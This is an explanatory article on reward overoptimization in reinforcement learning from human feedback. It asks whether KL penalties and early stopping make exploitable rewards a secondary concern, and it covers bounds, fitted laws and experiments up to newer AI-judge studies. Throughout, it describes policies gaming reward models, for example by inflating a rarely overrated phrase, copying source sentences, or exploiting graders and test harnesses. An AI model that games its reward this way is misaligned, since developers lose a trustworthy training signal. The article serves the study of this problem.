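# Do KL regularization and early stopping make an exploitable reward a secondary concern?

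## What does it mean to keep a model close to its starting point, and what is in dispute?

KL regularization and early stopping both limit how far reinforcement learning changes a language model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward only roughly measures most of what people want from a language model. KL regularization therefore subtracts a penalty from the reward for drifting from the model's original behavior, and early stopping ends training before the drift grows large.

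Researchers disagree about how well KL regularization and early stopping protect against an exploitable reward. Some think any reasonably accurate reward will do as long as the model stays near its starting point and training stops in time. Others think the reward's exploitable flaws determine how far training can usefully go.

### The training loop

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, described a training loop whose main parts later systems have kept. They started from GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, and used it as the reference policy. A policy is the set of probabilities with which a model chooses its outputs. The reference policy wrote four responses to each prompt, and a paid labeler picked the best one. A second network, the reward model, learned from these choices to score the preferred response above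 the others. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that changes a model in small steps, then trained a copy of the reference policy to write responses that the reward model scored highly. In some runs the researchers kept collecting labels for the changing policy's responses and retraining the reward model.

Many later systems start from a model already trained on demonstrations of good answers, and labelers usually compare two responses instead of four. Developers may also replace the reward model with an AI judge (a language model that grades responses) or an automatic check such as software tests. The score that training maximizes is called the proxy reward, whatever produces it. The gold reward is what the developer actually wants.

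The two differ partly because a reward model sees a limited number of comparisons, so it scores some responses differently than the labelers would have. The labelers' choices also depart from what the developer had in mind. Ziegler and colleagues ran into this second problem with summarization models trained on 60,000 human labels. The models copied whole sentences from the source text 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones, by 96% to 4% on the Reddit posts. Copying is quick to check, and the researchers concluded that labelers had been rewarding something other than the quality the researchers intended.

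Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, separate the same two gaps. Their experiments use a large fixed reward model in place of human labelers, so they measure the gap between proxy and labels but not the gap between labels and intent. Automatic checks have no labelers to mislead, but they do have loopholes. Nathan Lambert, in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, a lecture from his course on training with human feedback, points to models that exploit graders and test harnesses instead of solving the task.

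### KL divergence and the penalized objective

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained policy π has moved from the reference policy:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

The sum runs over all possible responses y to a prompt, and natural logarithms give the result in nats. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses: A is short and correct, B is fuller and better, and C contains an odd phrase that the reward model happens to score highly. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and after some training the policy gives them about 0.41, 0.47 and 0.12. The three terms of the sum are −0.217, 0.222 and 0.294, which add up to about 0.30 nats. The terms for A and B nearly cancel, so almost all of the distance comes from C, whose probability rose from 1% to 12%. This direction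 of the divergence heavily penalizes putting probability where the reference policy had little.

Language models have too many possible responses to compute the KL divergence by summing over all of them. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual shortcut, which is to sample responses from the policy being trained and add up the log probabilities that the policy and the starting model each assign to a response's tokens. Subtracting the starting model's total from the policy's gives a difference for each response, and the average of these differences estimates the divergence.

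The penalized objective charges β units of reward for each nat:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Its solution has a simple form. Multiply each reference probability by exp(r/β), then divide by the total Z so that the probabilities sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Solving this formula for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a response with zero reference probability therefore stays at zero however high its reward. But language models hardly ever assign an exact zero, so in practice a policy can put more probability on nearly any text, with a KL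 penalty for doing so.

The r in this formula is the proxy reward, errors included. Let the proxy rewards for A, B and C be 0, 1 and 3, and the gold rewards 0, 1 and −1. The optimal policies for three values of β then look like this:

| | A | B | C | KL (nats) | Mean proxy reward | Mean gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| β = 2 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
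| β = 1 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 2.2 | 2.07 | −0.28 |

As the penalty weakens, the proxy reward keeps rising, while the gold reward rises a little and then collapses. That collapse is overoptimization, and large experiments have measured curves of the same general shape. The numbers here are invented and show only the mechanism, but both sides of the dispute can find support in them. A β of 1 or 2 prevents the collapse. But no value of β lifts the gold reward above 0.37, whereas training on the gold reward itself would reach 0.66 at the same 0.30 nats.

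### A fixed penalty, a target, or an early stop

With a fixed penalty, developers choose β in advance and accept whatever distance results. Ziegler and colleagues used a β of 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. Runs with the same β that differed only in their random seed sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare.

For some experiments they therefore set a target KL divergence and let β vary. Their controller divides the gap between the measured KL divergence and the target by the target, clips the result to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplies β by one plus a tenth of it. So β rises by up to 2% per step when the KL divergence is above the target and falls by up to 2% when it is below. The targets were 6 nats for vividly descriptive continuations of a story and 10 nats for cheerful ones. A target like this also pushes the policy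 away from its starting point, because β keeps falling until the policy reaches the target, whereas a cap only limits how far the policy can go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use a cap in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, maximizing the expected proxy reward over all policies whose KL divergence from the reference policy is at most K, the KL budget.

Early stopping limits the policy's distance from its starting point without a penalty, because the divergence begins at zero and grows as training proceeds. Gao and colleagues found that in their setup the gold reward depended only on the KL divergence reached, with or without a penalty, and they likened the penalty's effect to early stopping. They also warned that this result might be sensitive to their training settings. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations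 Reduces Output Diversity*, note that developers do not always include an explicit penalty. They argue that the policy typically stays close anyway, because training starts from the base policy and rarely runs to convergence. This argument holds only while runs stay short, and some recent training with far more compute has dropped the KL term.

### Accuracy and exploitability

A proxy reward's accuracy is how often it ranks responses from some fixed distribution the same way the gold reward does. Its exploitability is how much proxy reward a policy can gain by moving away from the reference policy without a matching gain in gold reward. A proxy reward can be accurate but highly exploitable.

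An AI judge might rank 95% of ordinary pairs correctly but always overrate one rare phrase. If that phrase appears in one of every 10,000 responses from the reference policy, about one pair in 5,000 contains it, so the flaw can lower the judge's measured accuracy by at most 0.02 percentage points. A test set of 1,000 pairs has about an 80% chance of not containing the phrase at all.

When a policy is trained against this judge, and the phrase is as common in good responses as in bad ones, the exponential solution multiplies the odds of the phrase by exp(bonus/β), where the bonus is the amount by which the judge overrates it. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their rewards so that reference responses had a standard deviation of 1. On that scale, with β at 0.1, a bonus of 0.92 turns odds of one in 10,000 into even odds. Putting the phrase into every response takes ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats, of KL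 divergence, which is less than the 10 nats they allowed for cheerful continuations. A judge that is also right on 95% of pairs, but whose mistakes are scattered so that no recognizable feature of a response earns a bonus, would give a policy much less to exploit.

The phrase is a realistic example, since Lambert lists repeating rare tokens that happen to raise the score among his examples of exploiting a reward model. The other side can fairly reply that the exponential formula describes where training ends up if it runs to the optimum, and the policies of Ziegler and colleagues were still well short of it after 2 million responses. The reference policy would write the phrase only about 200 times in that many responses, so a run that stops early may never exploit the phrase much. Whether it does depends on how quickly the training algorithm amplifies rare successes, which the accuracy figure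 does not measure.

### The two positions

The practitioner's strongest argument is that staying close to the reference policy keeps the model where the reward is reliable. Labelers mostly compare responses from the reference policy or closely related models, so the reward model is most accurate on that kind of text. It doesn't need to be right about strange text that the policy will never write. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues wrote that one purpose of the KL term is to keep the policy from moving too far from the range where the reward is valid. In 2026, Lambert described a KL term as part of most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback, and in September of that year Aouad and colleagues called a pre-specified divergence budget the "consensus recipe" against overoptimization.

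Aouad and colleagues also support the recipe with a theorem. In their model, a policy with KL budget K, trained on M preference comparisons, can raise the gold reward by at most about σ√(2 min{K, log(pM)}). Here σ is the spread of gold rewards among responses, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, since a larger budget brings no further gain and risks overoptimization. To show that a policy can come near the bound, they construct a proxy reward that is the best possible estimate given the comparisons, which rules out an overrated phrase. They do not make the stronger claim that is in dispute, which is that a reward's flaws stop mattering once the budget is right.

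Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, took the opposing view in August 2024 (quoted in Willison, 2024). He called the reward model in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) "just a vibe check" and said "you can't even run RLHF for too long" before the model learns to game it. His remedy was a better reward, one as objective as winning a game. Lambert describes over-optimization with a learned reward as "fundamental and unavoidable" in his textbook, and his lecture includes the line "Optimizing a proxy hard enough always breaks it."

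A practitioner can accept nearly all of this and reply that if long runs go wrong, runs should be short. Lambert himself names the KL penalty as the main control in practice. Both sides expect the gold reward to rise and then fall. They disagree about whether the reward's flaws determine how high the gold reward peaks or only where it peaks, and about what can go wrong before then. The practitioner's view therefore amounts to three testable claims.

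1. A well-stopped run gets most of the available gain, whatever the reward's flaws. The test is to train against rewards of equal accuracy with different flaws, stop each run at its best point, and compare the peaks in gold reward. Peaks at similar heights would make exploitability a secondary concern. Peaks at very different heights would mean that the flaws had decided how much training could achieve.

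2. Developers can find the stopping point. The proxy reward is no guide, because it goes on rising after the gold reward has turned down. Aouad and colleagues located the peak in their experiments by reading off the gold reward, which they could do because their gold reward was itself a model. A developer who is training an assistant for the public has no such reading, and has to make do with fresh human ratings, a second reward model or a rule of thumb for the budget.

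3. Nothing seriously bad fits inside the budget. KL divergence counts how much the probabilities change and ignores what the responses do. Gao and colleagues, whose curves use it as their yardstick, note that very small, well-targeted changes to a policy could alter its behavior substantially within a small KL budget. A contributor to the LessWrong thread *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* suspects that the term works mostly sentence by sentence. It would keep the prose natural, on this account, and do little to restrain a plan that the prose lays out, so that blatant exploitation of the reward could arrive in fluent paragraphs. That is an intuition without a measurement behind it. If it is right, a run could stop exactly at its peak in average quality and still contain the behavior that the budget was supposed to exclude.

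## Why should staying close to the reference policy limit the damage from a flawed reward?

Practitioners argue that a policy near the reference policy stays where the reward is reliable, and a short calculation quantifies this. If large reward errors are rare enough under the reference policy, a policy within K nats of KL divergence from it can have an average error at most σ√(2K) higher, where σ measures the size of the errors. If the errors are also independent of quality, the gold reward never declines, however long training runs.

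### A cap on the error a policy can collect

Write ε(y) for the reward error of a response y, and ε̄ for its average under the reference policy. The derivation starts from the penalized objective, whose maximum is β ln Z, where Z is the reference policy's average of exp(r/β). Set β to 1 and put any function f in place of the reward. Since no policy can exceed the maximum, every policy satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f]\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\ln\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\left[\exp(f)\right]$$

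This inequality trades an average over the trained policy's responses, which nobody has seen yet, for an average over the reference policy's responses. Now choose f = t(ε − ε̄) for some positive number t, and divide by t. For a policy within K nats,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\varepsilon]-\bar\varepsilon\;\le\;\frac{K}{t}+\frac{1}{t}\ln\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\left[\exp\big(t(\varepsilon-\bar\varepsilon)\big)\right]$$

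The last step needs an assumption about the errors. They are sub-Gaussian with scale σ if the logarithm on the right is at most t²σ²/2 for every t. A normal distribution with standard deviation σ meets this condition exactly, and other sub-Gaussian distributions have tails at least as thin. The right-hand side then becomes K/t + tσ²/2, which is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\varepsilon]-\bar\varepsilon\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2K}$$

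Aouad and colleagues use the same steps to derive an upper bound on the gain in gold reward. They trace the square root to Russo and Zou's 2016 analysis of the bias that comes from selecting the best-looking of many noisy results.

The bound holds for any training algorithm. It doesn't require the errors to be independent of quality, so it covers even a policy that maximizes the error itself. It does require a finite KL divergence, which rules out responses that have zero probability under the reference policy. The most important condition is that the errors are sub-Gaussian, and the bound no longer holds when they are heavy-tailed. Bounded errors always meet this condition, with σ at most half the width of their range. But Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, points out that reward models usually end in a linear layer, so their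 scores have no built-in limit.

For rare errors, σ is much larger than the standard deviation of the errors. If the AI judge gives a bonus of b to its one-in-10,000 phrase, the standard deviation of the error is 0.01b, but the smallest σ that satisfies the condition is 0.233b, which is 23 times as large. With that σ, the bound reaches b at 9.2 nats, the KL divergence needed to put the phrase in every response. The bound is therefore accurate here, but a developer would have to know about the phrase to choose the right σ. A developer who estimated σ from the spread of errors on a test set would expect almost no damage.

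The same inequality limits how far the gold reward can fall. If gold rewards are normal with a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, no policy within K nats of it can lower their average by more than √(2K), whatever reward it trained on. At 0.1 nats, that limit is 0.45 standard deviations. At 8 nats, midway between the two targets that Ziegler and colleagues set, it is 4. Only about 3 in 100,000 reference responses score that far below average, so at 8 nats the limit alone gives little protection.

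### When the errors are independent of quality

The result is much better if the errors are unrelated to quality. Suppose that under the reference policy the gold reward and the error are independent, each normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the proxy reward is their sum. The optimal policy multiplies reference probabilities by exp(proxy/β), which splits into exp(gold/β) times exp(error/β). Each factor shifts its own normal distribution up by 1/β without changing its shape and adds 1/(2β²) nats of KL divergence from the reference policy, for a total of 1/β² nats.

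With a KL budget of K = 8 nats, the shift 1/β is √8, or 2.83. The gold reward and the error each rise by 2.83, so the proxy reward rises by 5.66. Optimizing a perfect reward with the same budget would have raised the gold reward by 4. The flawed reward therefore achieves 71% of the possible gain, and this percentage is the same at every budget. The gold reward never falls, so there is no need to stop early to protect it. Doubling the budget to 16 nats would achieve the full gain of 4.

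In this setting the share of the gain equals the correlation between proxy and gold reward on reference responses, and accuracy on pairs determines that correlation. (For normal scores with correlation ρ, the proxy ranks a fraction 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π of pairs correctly.)

| Pairs ranked correctly | Share of the possible gain | Gold gain at 8 nats | Nats needed to gain 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 45% | 1.82 | 38.8 |
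| 75% | 71% | 2.83 | 16.0 |
| 85% | 89% | 3.56 | 10.1 |
| 95% | 99% | 3.95 | 8.2 |

This is close to the strongest case for "any reasonably accurate reward". A reward that ranks 85% of pairs correctly loses only a ninth of the gain, and further accuracy adds little.

Gao and colleagues derive the same division from a different direction. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They use the name regressional Goodhart for the mildest form, in which selecting for a high score also selects for noise. Their identity gives the expected gold reward of a response with a known proxy score. For each extra unit of proxy reward, the gold reward rises by

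$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

If the gold reward and the error have equal variances, the gold gain is half the proxy gain, so a proxy gain of 5.66 gives a gold gain of 2.83. The proof requires the gold reward to be normally distributed and the error to be independent of it and either normal or confined to a very narrow range.

The distributions need not be normal. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if error and gold reward are independent and light-tailed, and gold reward has no upper limit, the optimal policy's gold reward grows without bound as β falls to zero. The exponential splits as before, so at a given β the policy weights good responses exactly as strongly as it would under a perfect reward, and the error only adds KL divergence.

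Best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, behaves much the same way. Mroueh proves that its KL divergence is at most ln n − (n−1)/n, so 8 nats corresponds to picking the best of about 8,100 responses. In the normal example, this gives a gold gain of about 2.7, close to the optimal policy's 2.83.

### Why the bound guarantees no improvement and predicts no peak

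The guarantee is much weaker without independence. The gain in gold reward is the gain in proxy reward minus the gain in error, so a developer can be sure of an improvement only if the measured proxy gain exceeds σ√(2K), the cap on the gain in error. In the normal example it does (5.66 against 4), so the gold gain is at least 1.66. But if the policy gained only 3.5 on a flawed reward at 8 nats, with the same σ of 1, the error could account for all of it. Cutting the budget to 2 nats would not help if the proxy gain also follows a square root, because the gain would drop to 1.75 and the cap to 2. The developer also usually can't observe gold rewards, and σ depends on them.

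The bound also rises smoothly with K, without a turning point, and in the independent case so does the gold reward. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, however, the gold reward peaked and then fell. They reasoned that if regressional Goodhart were the only effect, the gold reward would have to rise whenever the proxy reward did, so either their reward models' errors broke the assumptions or another effect was present. They hold extremal Goodhart mainly responsible, meaning that the policy leaves the range of text on which the reward model was trained. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

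Errors can also produce a peak with no bias at any level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in a footnote. The gold reward is normal with variance 1. When it lies between −1 and 1, the error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4, and otherwise there is no error. The proxy is thus right on average for every value of the gold reward, and only its noise depends on quality. Now keep only the responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold:

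- With a threshold of 1, 37% of responses remain, which costs 0.98 nats, and their average gold reward is 0.74.
- With a threshold of 3, 5% remain, which costs 2.96 nats, and the average has dropped to 0.34.

An independent error of the same overall variance would have taken the average from 0.60 to 1.03. The gold reward drops because a truly excellent response is much rarer than a mediocre one with a lucky error, and strict selection fills up with lucky mediocre ones. (Kwa and colleagues state that the average tends to 0 as the threshold rises. Working out the integral gives a slow climb back toward 1, but either way it stays bounded, whereas with independent errors it would grow forever.)

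They attribute the peaks that Gao and colleagues found to this kind of dependence, and suggest that responses with large errors trigger features of the reward model that people actively dislike. This is an inference, since they did not measure the dependence, and they mention heavy-tailed errors in the original reward models as another possible explanation.

Reward errors that depend on quality and errors that appear only away from the reference policy are more similar than they sound. Every text has some reference probability, so an error that appears only in strange text is an error that depends on quality in a region the reference policy rarely visits. Samples from the reference policy would show hardly any of this error, but they are enough to predict how training begins. When the KL penalty is very strong, loosening it slightly changes the gold reward in proportion to the covariance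 of proxy and gold reward under the reference policy. Any proxy reward that correlates positively with gold reward on ordinary text therefore helps at first. The later effect depends on responses that are too rare in ordinary text to measure.

### What the published guarantees assume

Mroueh applies the square-root bound to the reward being optimized. If that reward is sub-Gaussian under the reference policy, no algorithm can raise its average by more than σ√(2K). If its tails are somewhat fatter, or sub-gamma, the limit gains an extra term proportional to K. Sub-gamma tails in the reward's errors would loosen the bound on those errors in the same way, and it would grow in proportion to K instead of √K when K is large.

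He also gives two results that carry the ceiling over from the proxy to the gold reward. One assumes that the proxy overestimates the gold reward by at least δ for every nat of distance between the reference policy and the policy that training on the gold reward with the same penalty would produce. If that distance equals K, the distance of the policy trained on the proxy, the ceiling on the gold gain is σ√(2K) − δK, which peaks at K = σ²/(2δ²). Gao and colleagues observed a curve of this shape, but here the peak follows from the assumption, and the theory gives no way to find δ without gold rewards.

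Mroueh's other result, for best-of-n sampling, assumes that the proxy is wrong by at most a fixed amount on any response. Errors can then lower the true reward by at most twice that amount, however large n becomes. This would nearly settle the dispute in the practitioner's favor if the assumption held, but Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, report that in many realistic cases the proxy can be arbitrarily far off in some situations.

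Other guarantees replace KL divergence with χ² divergence. Where KL divergence averages the logarithm of π/π_ref, χ² divergence averages the ratio itself, minus one. The advantage is that χ² works with the ordinary average error that a test set can estimate. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[|\varepsilon|\big]\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[\varepsilon^2]}\;\sqrt{1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

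For the overrated phrase, the first factor is 0.01b. A policy that writes the phrase every time has a χ² divergence of 9,999, so the second factor is 100 and the bound is b, which is again exact. The KL divergence of the same policy is only 9.2 nats.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL regularization is too weak to prevent overfitting to a learned reward. If rewards span a range of 10β, where β is the penalty's weight, a KL penalty lets the optimal policy multiply a response's probability by up to about 22,000, against roughly 11 with their χ² penalty. They prove that their method does about as well as any policy whose typical responses the reference policy also produces often enough. The proof assumes that labelers choose according to a standard model of noisy preferences, that implied rewards stay within a fixed range, and that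 the trained model can represent the optimal policy. The last assumption in effect means that the reward model could be exactly right given enough data, so the guarantee covers errors from too few comparisons but not flaws that would remain with more of them.

Laidlaw and colleagues allow for such permanent flaws. They assume only that proxy and gold reward have a correlation r on the reference policy's behavior. Measuring both gains in standard deviations under the reference policy, they prove

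$$\text{gold gain}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}\right)$$

They add that this does not promise an improvement, but a positive right-hand side proves that one occurred. They also note that the usual KL objective has no comparable guarantee. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains the policy on a worst-case bound of this kind over all gold rewards with the assumed correlation.

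Because the inequality rests on such weak assumptions, it guarantees little in the normal example, where r is 0.71. For the policy that KL-regularized training produces, the guaranteed gold gain is positive only up to 0.63 nats and never exceeds 0.19. For a policy trained under a χ² penalty, the guaranteed gain stays positive up to a larger distance, but still reaches zero before 2 nats. At 8 nats, where the true gain is 2.83, the inequality guarantees only that the loss is no worse than about 3,000 standard deviations. Correlation on ordinary text can therefore guarantee a small improvement close to the reference policy, but at the distances where Ziegler and colleagues trained, any guarantee requires knowing something about the errors themselves.

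## What do the measured overoptimization curves show?

Most experiments that track both proxy and gold reward find overoptimization, although in some runs the gold reward levels off instead of falling. Better reward models usually give a higher peak in gold reward, at a greater KL distance from the initial policy, so a developer who stops every run at its peak still gets less gold reward from a worse model. On the curve that best fits reinforcement learning, the shortfall is slight at a KL distance of one or two nats and grows large beyond about ten.

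### The founding experiment

Human labels are too expensive to measure the gold reward at many points along many runs. In place of human labelers, Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 project to make GPT-3 follow instructions, and treated its score as the gold reward. The model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred, so the labels contained no noise. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these comparisons and used the rest for validation.

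The researchers then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, and had the gold model score the results. The main PPO runs had no KL penalty, so the length of a run determined how far the policy moved from the reference policy. All scores are relative to the reference policy's average, and the gold scores have a variance of 1.

One of their prompts asks what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 responses, as ranked by a 12-million-parameter proxy, was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole, with scores of 0.95 and 0.55. Gold scores for single prompts jump around like this, and the curves are smooth only when averaged over many prompts.

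### Two fitted laws

Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas describe the average gold reward R, one for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

Here β is a fitted coefficient, not the weight of a KL penalty. In both formulas, α sets the early rate of gain and β sets how quickly the gain declines. The researchers attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) with a gold reward of α²/(4β).

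They chose these functional forms by trial, so the best evidence for them is a successful prediction. They settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it still held when they ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The RL formula has had no such advance test, though they did fit it to the early part of each run and compare the extrapolation with the rest. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which the true reward has a single turning point as n grows, and shows that the result carries over when KL divergence replaces n.

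At a given KL divergence, PPO produced less optimization and less overoptimization than best-of-n. Since best-of-n comes close to the most proxy reward that a given KL divergence allows, much of PPO's KL divergence must have come from changes that didn't raise proxy reward. For example, switching from American to British spelling throughout would move a policy slightly away from the reference policy without affecting either reward. The two methods looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward instead of KL divergence, although PPO reached a higher peak.

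A KL budget doesn't transfer between optimization methods. If the gold reward peaks at 6 nats under best-of-n, a PPO run against the same reward model would probably still be improving at that KL.

### Reward model size, data and policy size

Larger reward models gave higher gold rewards. Under best-of-n, both coefficients, α and β, changed smoothly and roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Under PPO, a single α fit reward models of every size, while β fell as they grew. Reward model size therefore barely affected the early gains from reinforcement learning and mainly affected how long they lasted.

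More data also helped, though the pattern was less regular. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size. Training on 8,000 different comparisons improved the results, but going over the same 2,000 four times did not. Aouad and colleagues later examined the relation to data, which this experiment had left open. Using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, they found that the peak gold reward grows with the square root of the logarithm of the amount of data, as in their theorem.

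Gao and colleagues also suspected that two reward models with the same validation loss, meaning they predict held-out comparisons equally well, would withstand optimization equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data. Their best-of-1,000 results gave weak support for this. The question matters for the dispute because accuracy and resistance to exploitation improved together throughout the experiment. The curves therefore establish that worse reward models peak lower, but leave open whether equally accurate models with different flaws would peak at different heights.

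Policy size had surprisingly little effect on overoptimization. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The comparison covered only two policy sizes.

### Where the peak lies and what a flaw costs

The RL formula has a convenient peak. Setting its derivative, α − β ln d − β, to zero gives

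$$\ln d^*=\frac{\alpha}{\beta}-1,\qquad R(d^*)=\beta d^*$$

Suppose two reward models have the same α, as the constant α under PPO suggests. Let α be 1 for both, and let β be 0.5 for the more exploitable model and 0.4 for the other. These values are illustrative, not fitted.

| KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward, β = 0.5 | Gold reward, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.17 | 1.22 |
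| 7.4 | **1.36** (peak) | 1.63 |
| 20 | 1.12 | **1.79** (peak) |
| 55 | 0.00 | 1.48 |

The two reward models do equally well at 1 nat and differ by 4% at 2 nats, so a developer with a KL budget that tight has little reason to care which one she uses. With a loose budget and perfect stopping, the better reward model yields 32% more. No stopping rule can recover that difference, because the weaker one yields at most 1.36. Each side of the dispute is right about some rows of this table, and they mostly disagree about which rows matter in practice.

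Under the same formula, a developer needs only a rough idea of where the gold reward peaks. If x is the ratio of d to its value at the peak, the gold reward is the peak reward times x(1 − ln x), for any α and β. Stopping at half the peak's KL divergence still gives 95% of the peak reward, and stopping at twice the peak's gives 92%. The gain disappears only at 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. In the example, a 20% reduction in β adds several times more gold reward than precise timing does. The benefit of reducing β depends on the KL budget. A 1% cut raises the peak reward by about ln d* percent, which is 1% for a peak at 7.4 nats, 1.5% at 20 nats and nothing at 1 nat.

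None of this applies very close to the reference policy, where the RL formula fails. Its slope is infinite at d = 0. Below 1 nat, it predicts a higher gold score for the worse reward model, 0.83 against 0.81 at half a nat. Below about 0.19 nats, the curve with β = 0.5 also exceeds √(2K), the ceiling for normally distributed gold scores. Gao and colleagues knew about the slope and tried alternatives. Replacing ln d with ln(1 + d) fixed the slope but extrapolated much worse, and power laws needed an extra coefficient and gave results close to the logarithm's. The exact tie at 1 nat in the table comes from ln 1 being 0, so that row should be read as "about the same".

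### The same curve without a reward model

Overoptimization can occur without a separate reward model. When a policy maximizes reward minus a KL penalty, its log ratio to the reference policy, multiplied by the penalty weight, equals the reward up to a constant. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this relationship to train the policy so that its log ratio predicts which responses labelers preferred. The policy therefore serves as its own reward model.

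Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, each with seven penalty weights. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones, and the win rates stood in for the gold reward. Under all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When the penalty was weak, most runs did best a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data and then got worse.

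The RL formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a parabola in KL divergence. But a parabola in d, the square root of KL divergence, fitted about as well as the RL formula, and this is the shape of the best-of-n formula. The data therefore support a win rate that rises and then falls with the square root of KL divergence, but they can't distinguish between the two formulas.

DPO tends to exaggerate labelers' preference for longer answers, so length could have caused the hump. Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to the training of the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The hump remained and may have become worse, so the policy was exploiting more than length. At small KL divergences, the corrected model did worse than the uncorrected one.

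A response's length alone predicted the change in its probability better for small models and under tight KL budgets. A tight budget limited the total change, but a larger share of that change went into length. The researchers hypothesize that a policy with little room to change relies on the simplest feature that labelers seem to reward.

The hump appears even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, because the comparisons cover a tiny fraction of possible responses and the DPO loss does not determine what happens to the others. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain one comparison that prefers the first to the second and another that prefers the second to the first. A policy that splits its probability evenly between those two minimizes the loss, but so does one that puts all its probability on the third response, which no labeler saw.

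Model size mattered more here than in the PPO experiment. The 1-billion-parameter model reached much larger KL divergences and deteriorated almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model deteriorated less. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because under DPO a larger policy is also a larger reward model, and larger reward models were harder to exploit in both studies.

### Newer models and AI judges

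The rise and fall in gold reward has recurred with several different models. *APLOT* (2025) tested best-of-n on 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, with 8-billion-parameter proxies and a 27-billion-parameter gold model. With several established kinds of reward model, gold reward leveled off or declined beyond a KL distance of 2 nats on prompts unlike the reward models' training data. With the paper's proposed method, it kept rising over the whole range, which is some evidence that the reward models caused the early peak, not the KL distance itself.

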